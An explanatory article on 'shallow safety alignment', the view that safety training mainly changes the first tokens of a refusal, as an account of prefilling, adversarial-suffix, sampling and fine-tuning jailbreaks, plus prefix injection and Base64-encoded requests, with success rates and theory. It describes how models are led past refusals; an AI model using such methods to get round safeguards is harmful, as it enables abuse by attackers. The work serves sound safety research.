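# Shallow safety alignment as a single explanation for prefilling, suffix, sampling and fine-tuning attacks

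## Safety training, refusals and the four attacks

Shallow safety alignment is a proposed explanation for why it is so easy to "jailbreak" large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into answering requests their developers trained them to refuse. Since 2023 researchers have described several easy ways to do it. An attacker can write the first words of the model's answer, add an odd-looking string to the request, change the settings that govern how the model picks its words, or train the model a little further. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that these four attacks all work because safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. The paper, by researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a large machine-learning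 conference, according to O'Regan (2025) in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, a Princeton news article.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities based on the request and the tokens added so far, and the process repeats until a special token ends the answer.

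Write x for the request and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as its first token and gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 once "I" is in place. The opening "I cannot" then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A single tiny factor makes the whole product tiny, however large the other factors are. Each factor depends on the tokens before it but not on where those tokens came from, so the model computes the probability of y₂ the same way whether it produced y₁ itself or a person typed it.

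Three settings control how the software samples each token. Temperature sets how random the choice is. The software raises each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.99 and 0.01. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Top-k discards all but the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest, as AWS's *Request and Response* documentation explains for the Claude models that Amazon hosts.

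### What safety training rewards

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage does not teach the model to refuse requests. They then turn it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, usually by combining supervised fine-tuning with one or more methods that learn from preferences.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects requests paired with example answers, often written by people, and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make each token of those answers more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log P(yₜ | x, y₁, … yₜ₋₁) over all tokens yₜ of the answer to a request x. When the request is harmful, the example answer is a refusal, so training makes each refusal token more probable given the request and the refusal tokens before it.

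Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model on answers it writes itself instead of on fixed text. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A refusal of a harmful request gets a high score and a compliant answer a low one. The reward model scores only answers that the language model produces during training, so an answer that the language model almost never writes has almost no influence on the result.

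Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison, but without a separate reward model or new answers generated during training. The developer supplies pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the starting model. For a harmful request, the refusal is the preferred answer and the compliant text is the rejected one. DPO therefore trains the model against a specific harmful answer, which supervised fine-tuning on refusals never does directly. DPO is still a standard baseline in safety research, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it as one.

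Safety training produces formulaic refusals. Much of the evidence on shallow alignment comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023 after instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data. Qi and colleagues found that its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests in their test set. Responses from Gemma-7B-1.1-IT, a Google model of similar size, began with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

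### The four attacks and the access they need

Each attack requires control over something different: the prompt, the start of the answer, how tokens are sampled, or the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls all four. A customer of a company that keeps its weights private controls only what the company's programming interface (API) allows. Anthropic and OpenAI now allow much less than they did when researchers first described these attacks.

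In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies a few agreeable opening words as though the model had already written them, and the model continues from there. This takes no special skill on open weights. Some company interfaces also allow prefilling because it has legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Create a Message* documentation gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, where the developer starts the answer with "The best answer is (" so that the model only has to supply a letter. In 2025 Anthropic still recommended prefilling for skipping preambles and enforcing formats such as JSON, but its newest models no longer accept it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models return an error when a request contains a prefilled answer, as Claude Fable 5.1 already did.

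In an adversarial suffix attack, the attacker adds a string to the request that a computer search has found to make the model comply. The string is often gibberish to a human reader. The search usually aims only to make an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), computes gradients through a model, so it needs the weights of at least one model. Anyone with a chat window can use the finished string, because companies have to let customers write their own requests.

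A sampling attack changes the temperature, top-k or top-p but not the request. The attacker collects many answers to the same request under different settings and keeps any harmful ones. This works on open weights and on any interface that exposes the settings. Anthropic has also restricted these settings on some models. It returns an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and it tells users of Fable 5.2 to leave the settings out. The restriction doesn't cover every model Anthropic serves, since its *Claude Platform release notes* for November 3, 2026 still discuss requests that set non-default values on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

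A fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights. The attacker trains the aligned model further on a small set of examples that teach it to comply, and it stops refusing. If the weights are open, the attacker can do this on their own hardware. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that the attack also works through a company's fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads a dataset, the company runs the training, and the customer can use the altered model without seeing its weights. They did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over the data.

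OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It barred organisations new to fine-tuning from the platform on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will stop taking new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Even before these restrictions, according to a developer's post in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supervised fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

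These restrictions limit who can run an attack, but they don't make the model itself more robust. Anyone who obtained the weights of a model vulnerable to prefilling could still attack it that way. Most experiments on shallow alignment use open-weight models because researchers can try all four attacks on the same model and then examine its internals.

### Measuring attack success

Researchers compare attacks by giving a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many harmful answers it returns. Most work on shallow alignment uses HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests, with 30 in each of 11 categories. Qi and colleagues built it in their 2023 study from the prohibited uses listed in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. Recent work such as *DataShield* (2026) still uses it, along with a similar set named HarmBench.

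Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so another language model judges them. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 received the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and returned a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of requests whose answer scored 5. The team also compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters. The later paper on shallow alignment follows the same procedure, but calls the share of requests that draw a harmful answer the harmfulness rate only when there is no attack, and the attack success rate when there is one. On this measure, the base model Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully and its aligned version none, while for Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

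An attack's success rate depends on the test as well as the model, and the choice of requests alone can change it substantially. When Qi and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 65.6% of the requests in AdvBench but only 36.5% of those in HEx-PHI. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) describes fine-tuned models that behaved safely on AdvBench but complied with harmful requests from other sources. It therefore introduces DirectHarm4, a set with 100 plainly worded requests in each of four categories that had proved more likely to draw harmful answers.

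How successes are counted matters at least as much. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses a version of HEx-PHI with 300 requests in 10 categories and a HarmBench model as judge. For each request, it generates answers under 49 sampling settings, picks the worst with a scoring model, and sends only that one to the judge. If each answer independently had a 2% chance of being harmful, generating one answer per request would give a success rate of about 2%, but with 49 answers per request, roughly 63% of requests would produce at least one harmful answer. This rule suits an attacker who can retry freely, but its results aren't comparable to a rate from single answers.

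Success rates also depend on what a study counts as harmful. A judge with a general scoring guide can give full marks to an answer that sounds compliant but contains little of use. *GuidedBench*, a set of 200 cases for testing jailbreaks, tries to fix this by listing, for each question, the specific things a successful answer must contain. Small differences between two published success rates are therefore weak evidence. The case for shallow alignment rests mostly on large differences within single studies, which are much stronger evidence because the requests and the judge stay the same.

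### KL divergence

Success rates count finished answers. They can't show where in an answer safety training has altered the model, and for that researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P differs from another, Q. For each token, take the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, weight it by P's probability, and add up the results:

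D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

In a simplified example, the first token of the response to a harmful request is either "I" (the start of a refusal) or "Sure". The aligned model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Later in the response, the choice is between two other tokens. The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, so the divergence is only about 0.005. Training has changed the model's probabilities a great deal at the first token and hardly at all at the later one.

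The order of the two distributions matters. With the base model first, the opening position in the example gives 1.36 instead of 1.15. More important for reading the experiments, the divergence does not show whether a model has become safer or more dangerous. If the base model splits evenly between "I" and "Sure", a model that gives the refusal token "I" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1 both have a divergence of 0.37. Qi and colleagues make the same point about their own measurements and check them against actual attacks.

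The researcher takes a harmful request with a harmful answer already written, and gives both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer. The value at position k is the divergence between the two models' predictions for token k. Averaging these values over many requests gives a curve that shows how far training has moved the model's predictions at each position, from the first token of the answer onwards.

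## What shallow safety alignment means and what it is said to explain

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when training changes the base model's output probabilities primarily at "the very first few output tokens", just enough to produce a basic refusal. Their definition is the same in the paper's first release, in June 2024, and in the 2025 conference version. Deep safety alignment, by contrast, lets a model stop and refuse after it has begun a harmful answer.

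An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an aligned model receives a harmful request. With probability 0.01 it starts its answer harmfully, with a few words of compliance instead of a refusal. Once it has started that way, it goes on to a full harmful answer with probability 0.9. The probability of a harmful answer is then:

P(start) × P(continue) = 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

Suppose also that the base model started harmfully with probability 0.75 and continued with the same 0.9, for a total of 0.675. Safety training has then made harmful answers 75 times rarer, entirely by lowering the probability of a harmful start. A deeply aligned model might start harmfully as often as the shallowly aligned one but continue with a probability of only 0.05, for a total of 0.0005. Ordinary testing would barely distinguish the two aligned models, since on 330 requests the shallow one would give about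 three harmful answers and the deep one probably none. The difference becomes large only when something makes the models start harmfully. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first harmful token has probability 0 and everything after it has probability 1, so the model never gives a harmful answer unless someone else supplies the first token.

The definition doesn't specify how many tokens count as "few" or how small the later changes have to be. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a formal version that uses two positions in the answer. The aligned model's predictions closely match the refusals in its training data before the first position, and are nearly the same as the base model's after the second. Shallowness is still a matter of degree under this version, because the second position has no upper limit,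 and a model whose training affected the first 200 tokens of an answer could also qualify. *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Qi and colleagues did, stating that researchers already know that current aligned models differ from their base models "almost exclusively" over the first few tokens.

### Related ideas

Shallow safety alignment sounds similar to the older, broader superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the training examples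 dealt with toxic or malevolent requests, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. These samples are tiny, but reliable refusal may take more examples to teach than a good style.

Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis is about what a model learns from alignment, whereas shallow safety alignment is about which part of an answer the training affects. Either can be true without the other. A model might learn only a stock refusal from alignment yet use it to interrupt harmful text at the 200th token, in which case its alignment would be superficial in their sense but not shallow. Another model might learn many new facts during alignment while its refusals depended entirely on the first five tokens.

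Qi and colleagues present their results as supporting evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the hypothesis is too loosely stated for the results to support it much. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis doesn't precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters cite different kinds of evidence. Some cite how few examples alignment needs, some how few parameters it has to change, and others how much a good prompt can achieve without any training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not how superficial the alignment of existing models is. The same gap between what would work and what training actually did also affects the evidence for shallow safety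 alignment.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a confusingly similar name, "shallow alignment hypothesis", for the idea that some post-training changes a model's visible refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. This idea is not about token positions. The survey finds the evidence compatible with it in selected models, but insufficient to show that post-training affects only style.

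Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report a more closely related finding in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had aligned models answer 1,000 varied requests, always taking the most likely token, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the answer. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's top choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that differed most were stylistic ones such as "However" and "Thank", and refusal words such as "sorry". The KL divergence between the two models fell as the answer grew longer. From about the fifth token on, the aligned model's choice usually ranked among the base model's top five.

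That resembles the pattern Qi and colleagues report, but Lin and colleagues measured it along answers that the aligned model had written. If the aligned model refuses, the two models are compared on the refusal, and their predictions about how it continues may simply be similar. To learn about P(continue), one has to compare the models' predictions partway through a *harmful* answer, as Qi and colleagues did.

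"Depth" here means distance along the answer, counted in tokens, not the layers of computation inside the model or how hard it is to remove the model's refusals by changing its weights. Qi and colleagues note that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as whether it survives further training. A model's safety alignment can be shallow in its output but less shallow internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an internal safety signal that grows stronger as a harmful answer proceeds, and that becomes easy to read if one inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn.

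### Giving a base model a refusal opening

Qi and colleagues tested how much of the aligned models' safety comes from the stock refusals that open nearly all their answers to harmful requests. They began the answers of the Llama-2 and Gemma base models with a refusal and let the models continue. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that led to a harmful answer.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
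|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In shallow safety alignment, safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues think this makes sense because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to fulfil the request, and a base model will have learned that pattern in pre-training. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making refusal openings likely and leaving everything after them unchanged.

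The base models' lowest rates of harmful answers, 2.1% and 1.0%, came after the longest opening, "I apologize, but I cannot". After "I cannot" alone, the base Llama-2 still answered 16.4% of the requests harmfully, or about 54 of the 330, while the aligned models gave no harmful answers after any of these openings. In 2024 Qi and colleagues claimed that "I cannot fulfill" was enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one, but the 2025 version of their paper leaves this out. The claim is nearly true of Gemma, whose aligned version answered 2.1% of requests harmfully with no opening supplied. It's less true of Llama-2, whose base version answered 5.4% harmfully after that opening, while its aligned version answered none harmfully without one. So safety training affects more than the first two or three tokens, though it may not reach much further. An aligned model that has written "I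 apologize" will probably add "but I cannot" by itself, which completes the opening that works best on base models.

Only answers with the judge's top score count as harmful, so a base model that drifts into nonsense after "I cannot" would also count as safe. The low rates of harmful answers therefore don't prove that the base models wrote proper refusals.

Supplying a refusal did not quite eliminate harmful answers, because an answer can open with a refusal and turn harmful later. In the invented example, supplying a refusal sets P(start) to zero and should eliminate harmful answers, but only because the example leaves out this possibility. The omission matters little when nobody is attacking the model, but Lyu and colleagues built an attack on it by inserting a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal, after which the model may continue with harmful content.

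The larger limitation is that this experiment shows only that the shortcut would work. It doesn't show that the developers' training took it.

### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

Qi and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how training had changed the aligned models. They paired each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared the aligned and base models at each token of the answer. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. In terms of the example, training had greatly lowered P(start) and left P(continue) roughly unchanged.

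One reason to be careful with this result is that KL divergence doesn't show whether a change made the model safer or less safe. This isn't much of a problem for the original curve, because the aligned models' refusals show which way the opening changed, and a small divergence later on means little change in either direction. It matters more when someone treats a *high* divergence at later tokens as proof of deep alignment. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports a high and sustained divergence on safety data and takes it as evidence of a deep and persistent change. The divergence shows that the change persists, but other tests are needed to show that it is a good one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* avoids the problem by measuring how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer at each position.

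A more serious worry is that the early peak may have little to do with safety. Turning a base model into a chat model changes how it opens every answer. Qi and colleagues observe that instruction tuning makes a model highly confident in stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" on ordinary requests. Comparing a base model with an aligned one therefore measures the effects of chat and safety training together. Qi and colleagues don't plot the same curve for harmless requests with harmless answers, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it would slope downwards too.

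Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come close to providing the missing comparison in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. At each position they counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. With harmful requests and openings designed to get past a refusal, the count fell from 45 at the first few positions to 35 after about fifteen tokens. With ordinary instructions it fell from 30 to 25. These are declines of 22% and 17%, so most of the relative decline appears without any harmful content, although the counts are higher throughout in harmful contexts. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. The study compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the aligned version of Llama-3-8B, so some of the differences may come from the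 change of version.

*ShallowDefend* shows that the pattern of divergence between models depends heavily on which models are compared. It trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The aligned model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart spreads over the assessment and peaks near the token where the model decides. Both models diverge sharply from the original base model at the first token and stay apart from it throughout, because the base model starts answering at once. Someone who saw only the base-model comparison would mistake this difference in format for a difference in safety.

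I think this weakens the case for shallow alignment less than it first seems to, because the four attacks depend more on the low part of the curve than on the peak. If the aligned model predicts much the same continuation as the base model once a harmful answer is under way, it will tend to continue that answer, whatever produced the peak at the start.

The divergence at later positions isn't always very low, however. Bach and colleagues also plotted it for Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI requests and found about 1.8 at the early positions and about 0.5 at the late ones. If those figures use natural logarithms, a shift from 50–50 to 95–5 in a choice between two tokens would give a divergence of 0.5. This average could come from a few large changes or from many changes in punctuation, and the changes needn't affect whether the answer is harmful. But it is well above zero, so "primarily" the first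 few tokens is a better description than "almost exclusively".

The original measurements also covered only two model families, Llama-2 and Gemma, both at about seven billion parameters. Qi and colleagues chose them because they considered their safety alignment closest to that of the leading proprietary models. Bach and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer Llama model of similar size. The different curves in *SAVeR²* and *ShallowDefend* suggest that the pattern depends on how developers train a model, and that a language model's alignment needn't be shallow just because it writes one token at a time. None of these curves shows how shallow alignment is in the largest proprietary models, because plotting one requires token probabilities from both the aligned model and its base model.

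### From one weakness to four attacks

The argument that shallow alignment explains the four attacks has three steps:

1. Safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly at the opening tokens.
2. Prefilling, adversarial suffixes, changed sampling settings and fine-tuning each work by getting the model past those tokens.
3. Training that reaches deeper into the answer should therefore weaken all four attacks.

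The invented example shows why someone would find a single explanation attractive. Prefilling sets P(start) to 1, because the attacker writes the harmful opening. A suffix or a round of fine-tuning raises P(start), say to 0.5. Repeated sampling can leave P(start) at 0.01, because the attacker draws many answers. If the shallow model continues a harmful answer with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one of 100 independent answers is harmful is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. The table compares this model with the deep model, which continues a harmful answer with probability 0.05.

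| Attack | P(start) | Harm, shallow model | Harm, deep model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Suffix or fine-tuning | 0.5 | 45% | 2.5% |
| 100 sampled answers | 0.01 each time | 60% | 4.9% |
| Prefilling | 1 | 90% | 5% |

One change to the model weakens every attack by a factor of twelve or more. But the table is based on the assumption that attacks don't change P(continue), which is safe only for prefilling, where the weights, the request and the sampling settings stay the same. Even with prefilling, the attacker can look for an opening that the model is especially likely to continue.

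The other attacks can act on the whole answer. A suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can influence the 50th token as well as the first. Sampling settings apply to every token. If starting and continuing are each a single choice between complying and refusing, a temperature of 2 raises P(start) from 0.01 to about 0.09 but lowers P(continue) from 0.9 to 0.75. The attacker still gains, since the product rises from 0.009 to about 0.07. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses at every position. If it raised the deep model's P(start) to 0.5 and restored P(continue) to 0.9, the probability of harm would return to 45%, and the deeper alignment would have made no difference.

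So the third step doesn't follow from the first two alone, because it also requires that an attack can't undo the deeper training as easily as it gets past the opening. Qi and colleagues found early evidence against this, since their deepened model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. That doesn't refute the first step, because a model's alignment can be shallow, and an attack can exploit that, even if the attack would also have worked on a more deeply aligned model.

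The evidence for the second step varies too. A prefilling attack gets past the opening because the attacker supplies it. A suffix search usually optimises for an affirmative opening, but the finished suffix may have other effects. For fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues measured which tokens change most. For sampling, they mainly reasoned that a different draw can miss the refusal and lead to a different response.

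### How strong a claim?

"Shallow alignment explains these attacks" could mean at least three things. If shallowness is the *sole* cause of an attack's success, the attack changes only P(start), and a model with sufficiently deep alignment should resist it almost completely. If shallowness is the *main* cause, deepening the alignment should remove most of the attack's success, and something else accounts for the rest. If shallowness is a *contributing* cause, deepening the alignment should help somewhat, but other weaknesses might matter just as much. The answer can also differ between attacks, since shallowness might explain nearly all of the success of prefilling but only a small part of the success of fine-tuning.

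Qi and colleagues made stronger claims in the 2025 abstract and in their sentence about fine-tuning than they had in June 2024. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that their findings "help explain" multiple vulnerabilities. They also wrote in a heading that shallow alignment "may be" a source of many vulnerabilities, and called it "likely also an underlying driver" of fine-tuning attacks. In the 2025 version, they write in the abstract that shallow alignment "universally contributes" to multiple vulnerabilities, and they have dropped "likely" from the sentence about fine-tuning. But they add in the introduction that the notion offers a simple explanation for various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities". They are also more cautious in the conclusion, where they write that shallow alignment "may be a key component" of many of them.

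The two uses of "universally" don't contradict each other, because shallow alignment can contribute to all four attacks on the list without contributing to every attack that exists. The wording of the 2025 abstract requires only the weakest of the three readings, that shallow alignment "contributes" to these attacks. O'Regan's press article goes further, describing a "universal weakness" in chatbots and placing shallow alignment "at the heart" of the fine-tuning problem. But in the same article Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's senior authors, said that deep alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

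The claim that shallow alignment contributes to the attacks is the easiest to defend, because almost any improvement from deeper training would support it. Calling shallow alignment a *single* explanation of the four attacks requires a stronger claim, closer to saying that it is the main cause of each one.

### The earlier account and encoded requests

Before anyone spoke of shallow safety alignment, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

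Wei and colleagues' main example of competing objectives, the prefix injection attack, is very close to Qi and colleagues' idea. The user asks the model to begin its answer with a particular cheerful, agreeable phrase. Unlike in prefilling, the model writes the phrase itself. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model complies because training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions, and that it then carries on because a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening in its pre-training text. The second part of this explanation is about why P(continue) is high. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this attack and others had already exploited forms of the shallow alignment effect, and they claim credit for bringing them under one notion.

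Wei and colleagues tested their ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests, with the temperature at zero and people labelling the answers. Both models are from spring 2023, so the figures are dated. Prefix injection never succeeded with Claude v1.3. With GPT-4 it succeeded on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% when the injected phrase was just "Hello!", so the particular opening mattered, as both accounts would predict.

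Encoded requests fit the shallow account less well. Wei and colleagues wrote the same requests in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked for the answers in Base64 too. This succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, but only 3% with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. For that model, 91% of the results were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. The attack became possible only once models were capable enough to understand it, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The shallow account, which concerns a response's opening tokens, gives no reason to expect this.

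An attack works by getting past the opening tokens only if the model is disposed to refuse the request and the attack prevents the refusal from appearing or from mattering. With an encoded request, the failure more likely comes earlier, because the model doesn't treat the request as one it should refuse. A defender of the shallow account could reply that the encoding raises P(start), and in a sense it does, since the model complies instead of refusing. But every successful jailbreak produces an answer without an effective refusal at the start, so on that definition the account would cover every jailbreak without explaining any of them.

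The two accounts partly overlap even here. With GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded on 9% of requests and encoding only the answer on 6%, compared with 34% for encoding both. Wei and colleagues infer that what the model has already written in its answer influences whether it refuses. When the answer is in plain text, the model has another chance to detect the harm, and deeper alignment is meant to train it to refuse at that point.

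Later researchers still use the older account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis but notes that the reasons for many failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques a model can resist individually, provide evidence for mismatched generalisation.

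The accounts also lead to different remedies. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise the model can follow requests written in a form that its safeguards don't recognize. Training a model to recover from harmful openings wouldn't by itself make its safeguards that sophisticated. Qi and colleagues' deepened version of Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the success rate of an attack that presents requests as computer code from 82.5% to 53.5%. Deeper alignment therefore helped against an attack that the opening tokens don't obviously explain, but most attempts still succeeded.

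## Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

A shallowly aligned model has learned to open with a refusal but not to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. The four attacks seem to follow from this concentration of safety training on the first tokens. If whatever caused the concentration also makes a model continue a harmful answer, then shallowness is partly a symptom of that cause. Qi and colleagues gave informal reasons for the concentration in the original paper, and three later analyses offer explanations based on the mathematics of training.

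### What the training examples leave out

Qi and colleagues point out that people writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write one that gives a sentence of harmful help and then refuses. Every refusal in the training data starts at the first word, so the model has no examples of what to do after a harmful opening.

In RLHF the model trains on answers it writes itself. Once training has taught it to open nearly every answer with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what comes after one. In the invented example from the previous section, the base model starts harmfully with probability 0.75, so about 750 of every 1,000 answers give it a chance to learn to stop after a harmful opening. When that probability has fallen to 0.01, only about 10 do.

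DPO doesn't fit this explanation as well, because it does train the model against the later tokens of harmful answers. If DPO also produces shallow alignment, there must be another reason.

### Why confident predictions barely change

Lyu and colleagues propose that the reason is autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that writes token by token to continue the course its text has already taken. By their definition, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any tolerance ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which it always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε:

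P(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, … yₜ) > 1 − ε for every t > t_c

They assume that once a refusal or a harmful answer in the safety data is under way, the base model can predict every further token with near certainty, even if refusing and complying were equally likely at the start. The idea comes from texts such as computer code, where the rules of the language leave few options for what comes next.

Training adjusts a model's weights using the gradient, which measures how the training loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The model computes a score for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. When the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.8 for a refusal token with a probability of 0.2, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. If the base model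 already gives high probability to the rest of a refusal once it has begun, nearly all the pushing happens at the first few tokens.

That isn't quite enough to make alignment shallow, because a model uses the same weights at every position, so changes made for the opening could also alter later predictions. Lyu and colleagues show that confident predictions are also hard to change in this way. In a choice between two tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes one token's probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at even odds but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For a full vocabulary, they prove that the matrix of each probability's sensitivity to each score has an overall size below √(2ε), which is about 0.14 when ε is 0.01.

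The theorem extends this to a whole training run. After one training step, the later predictions have hardly moved, so they are still nearly certain and the next step hardly moves them either. Certainty does wear away a little each time. If a step moves the weights by a distance d, the tolerance grows to at most

εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + C√(2εₖ) d + (B/2) d²

Here C limits how strongly the scores respond to the weights, and B limits how sharply the next-token probabilities curve as the weights change. As long as the weights don't move too far in total, the trained model differs from the base model near the opening of a response and is close to it afterward.

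The same reasoning applies to DPO. Its gradient pushes the refusal's tokens up and the harmful answer's tokens down, and a harmful token that already has high probability under the base model is as hard to push down as a high-probability refusal token is to push up. DPO also multiplies every push by a common factor, which starts at one half and shrinks as the probability of the whole refusal rises relative to that of the whole harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues use only the fact that this factor stays below one, but its decline suggests another way that alignment could become shallow. If changing a few opening tokens is enough to separate the two answers, the factor shrinks for all tokens, and the later ones lose their training signal before their probabilities have changed much.

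### How certain base models really are

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024). They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and averaged the probability that the base model gave to the actual next token at each position. For both models and both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, far below the certainty in the theorem.

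If every token had a probability of 0.99, the base model would reproduce the next ten tokens of a given answer about nine times in ten. At 0.5 it would do so about once in a thousand attempts. The mathematical guarantee is also empty at this level, because with ε at 0.5 the bound √(2ε) equals 1, and the sensitivity matrix is smaller than 1 for any distribution, including the one at the first token. The average probably mixes some nearly certain tokens with others that are very uncertain. The argument would hold for the nearly certain ones, but the theorem requires certainty at every late position.

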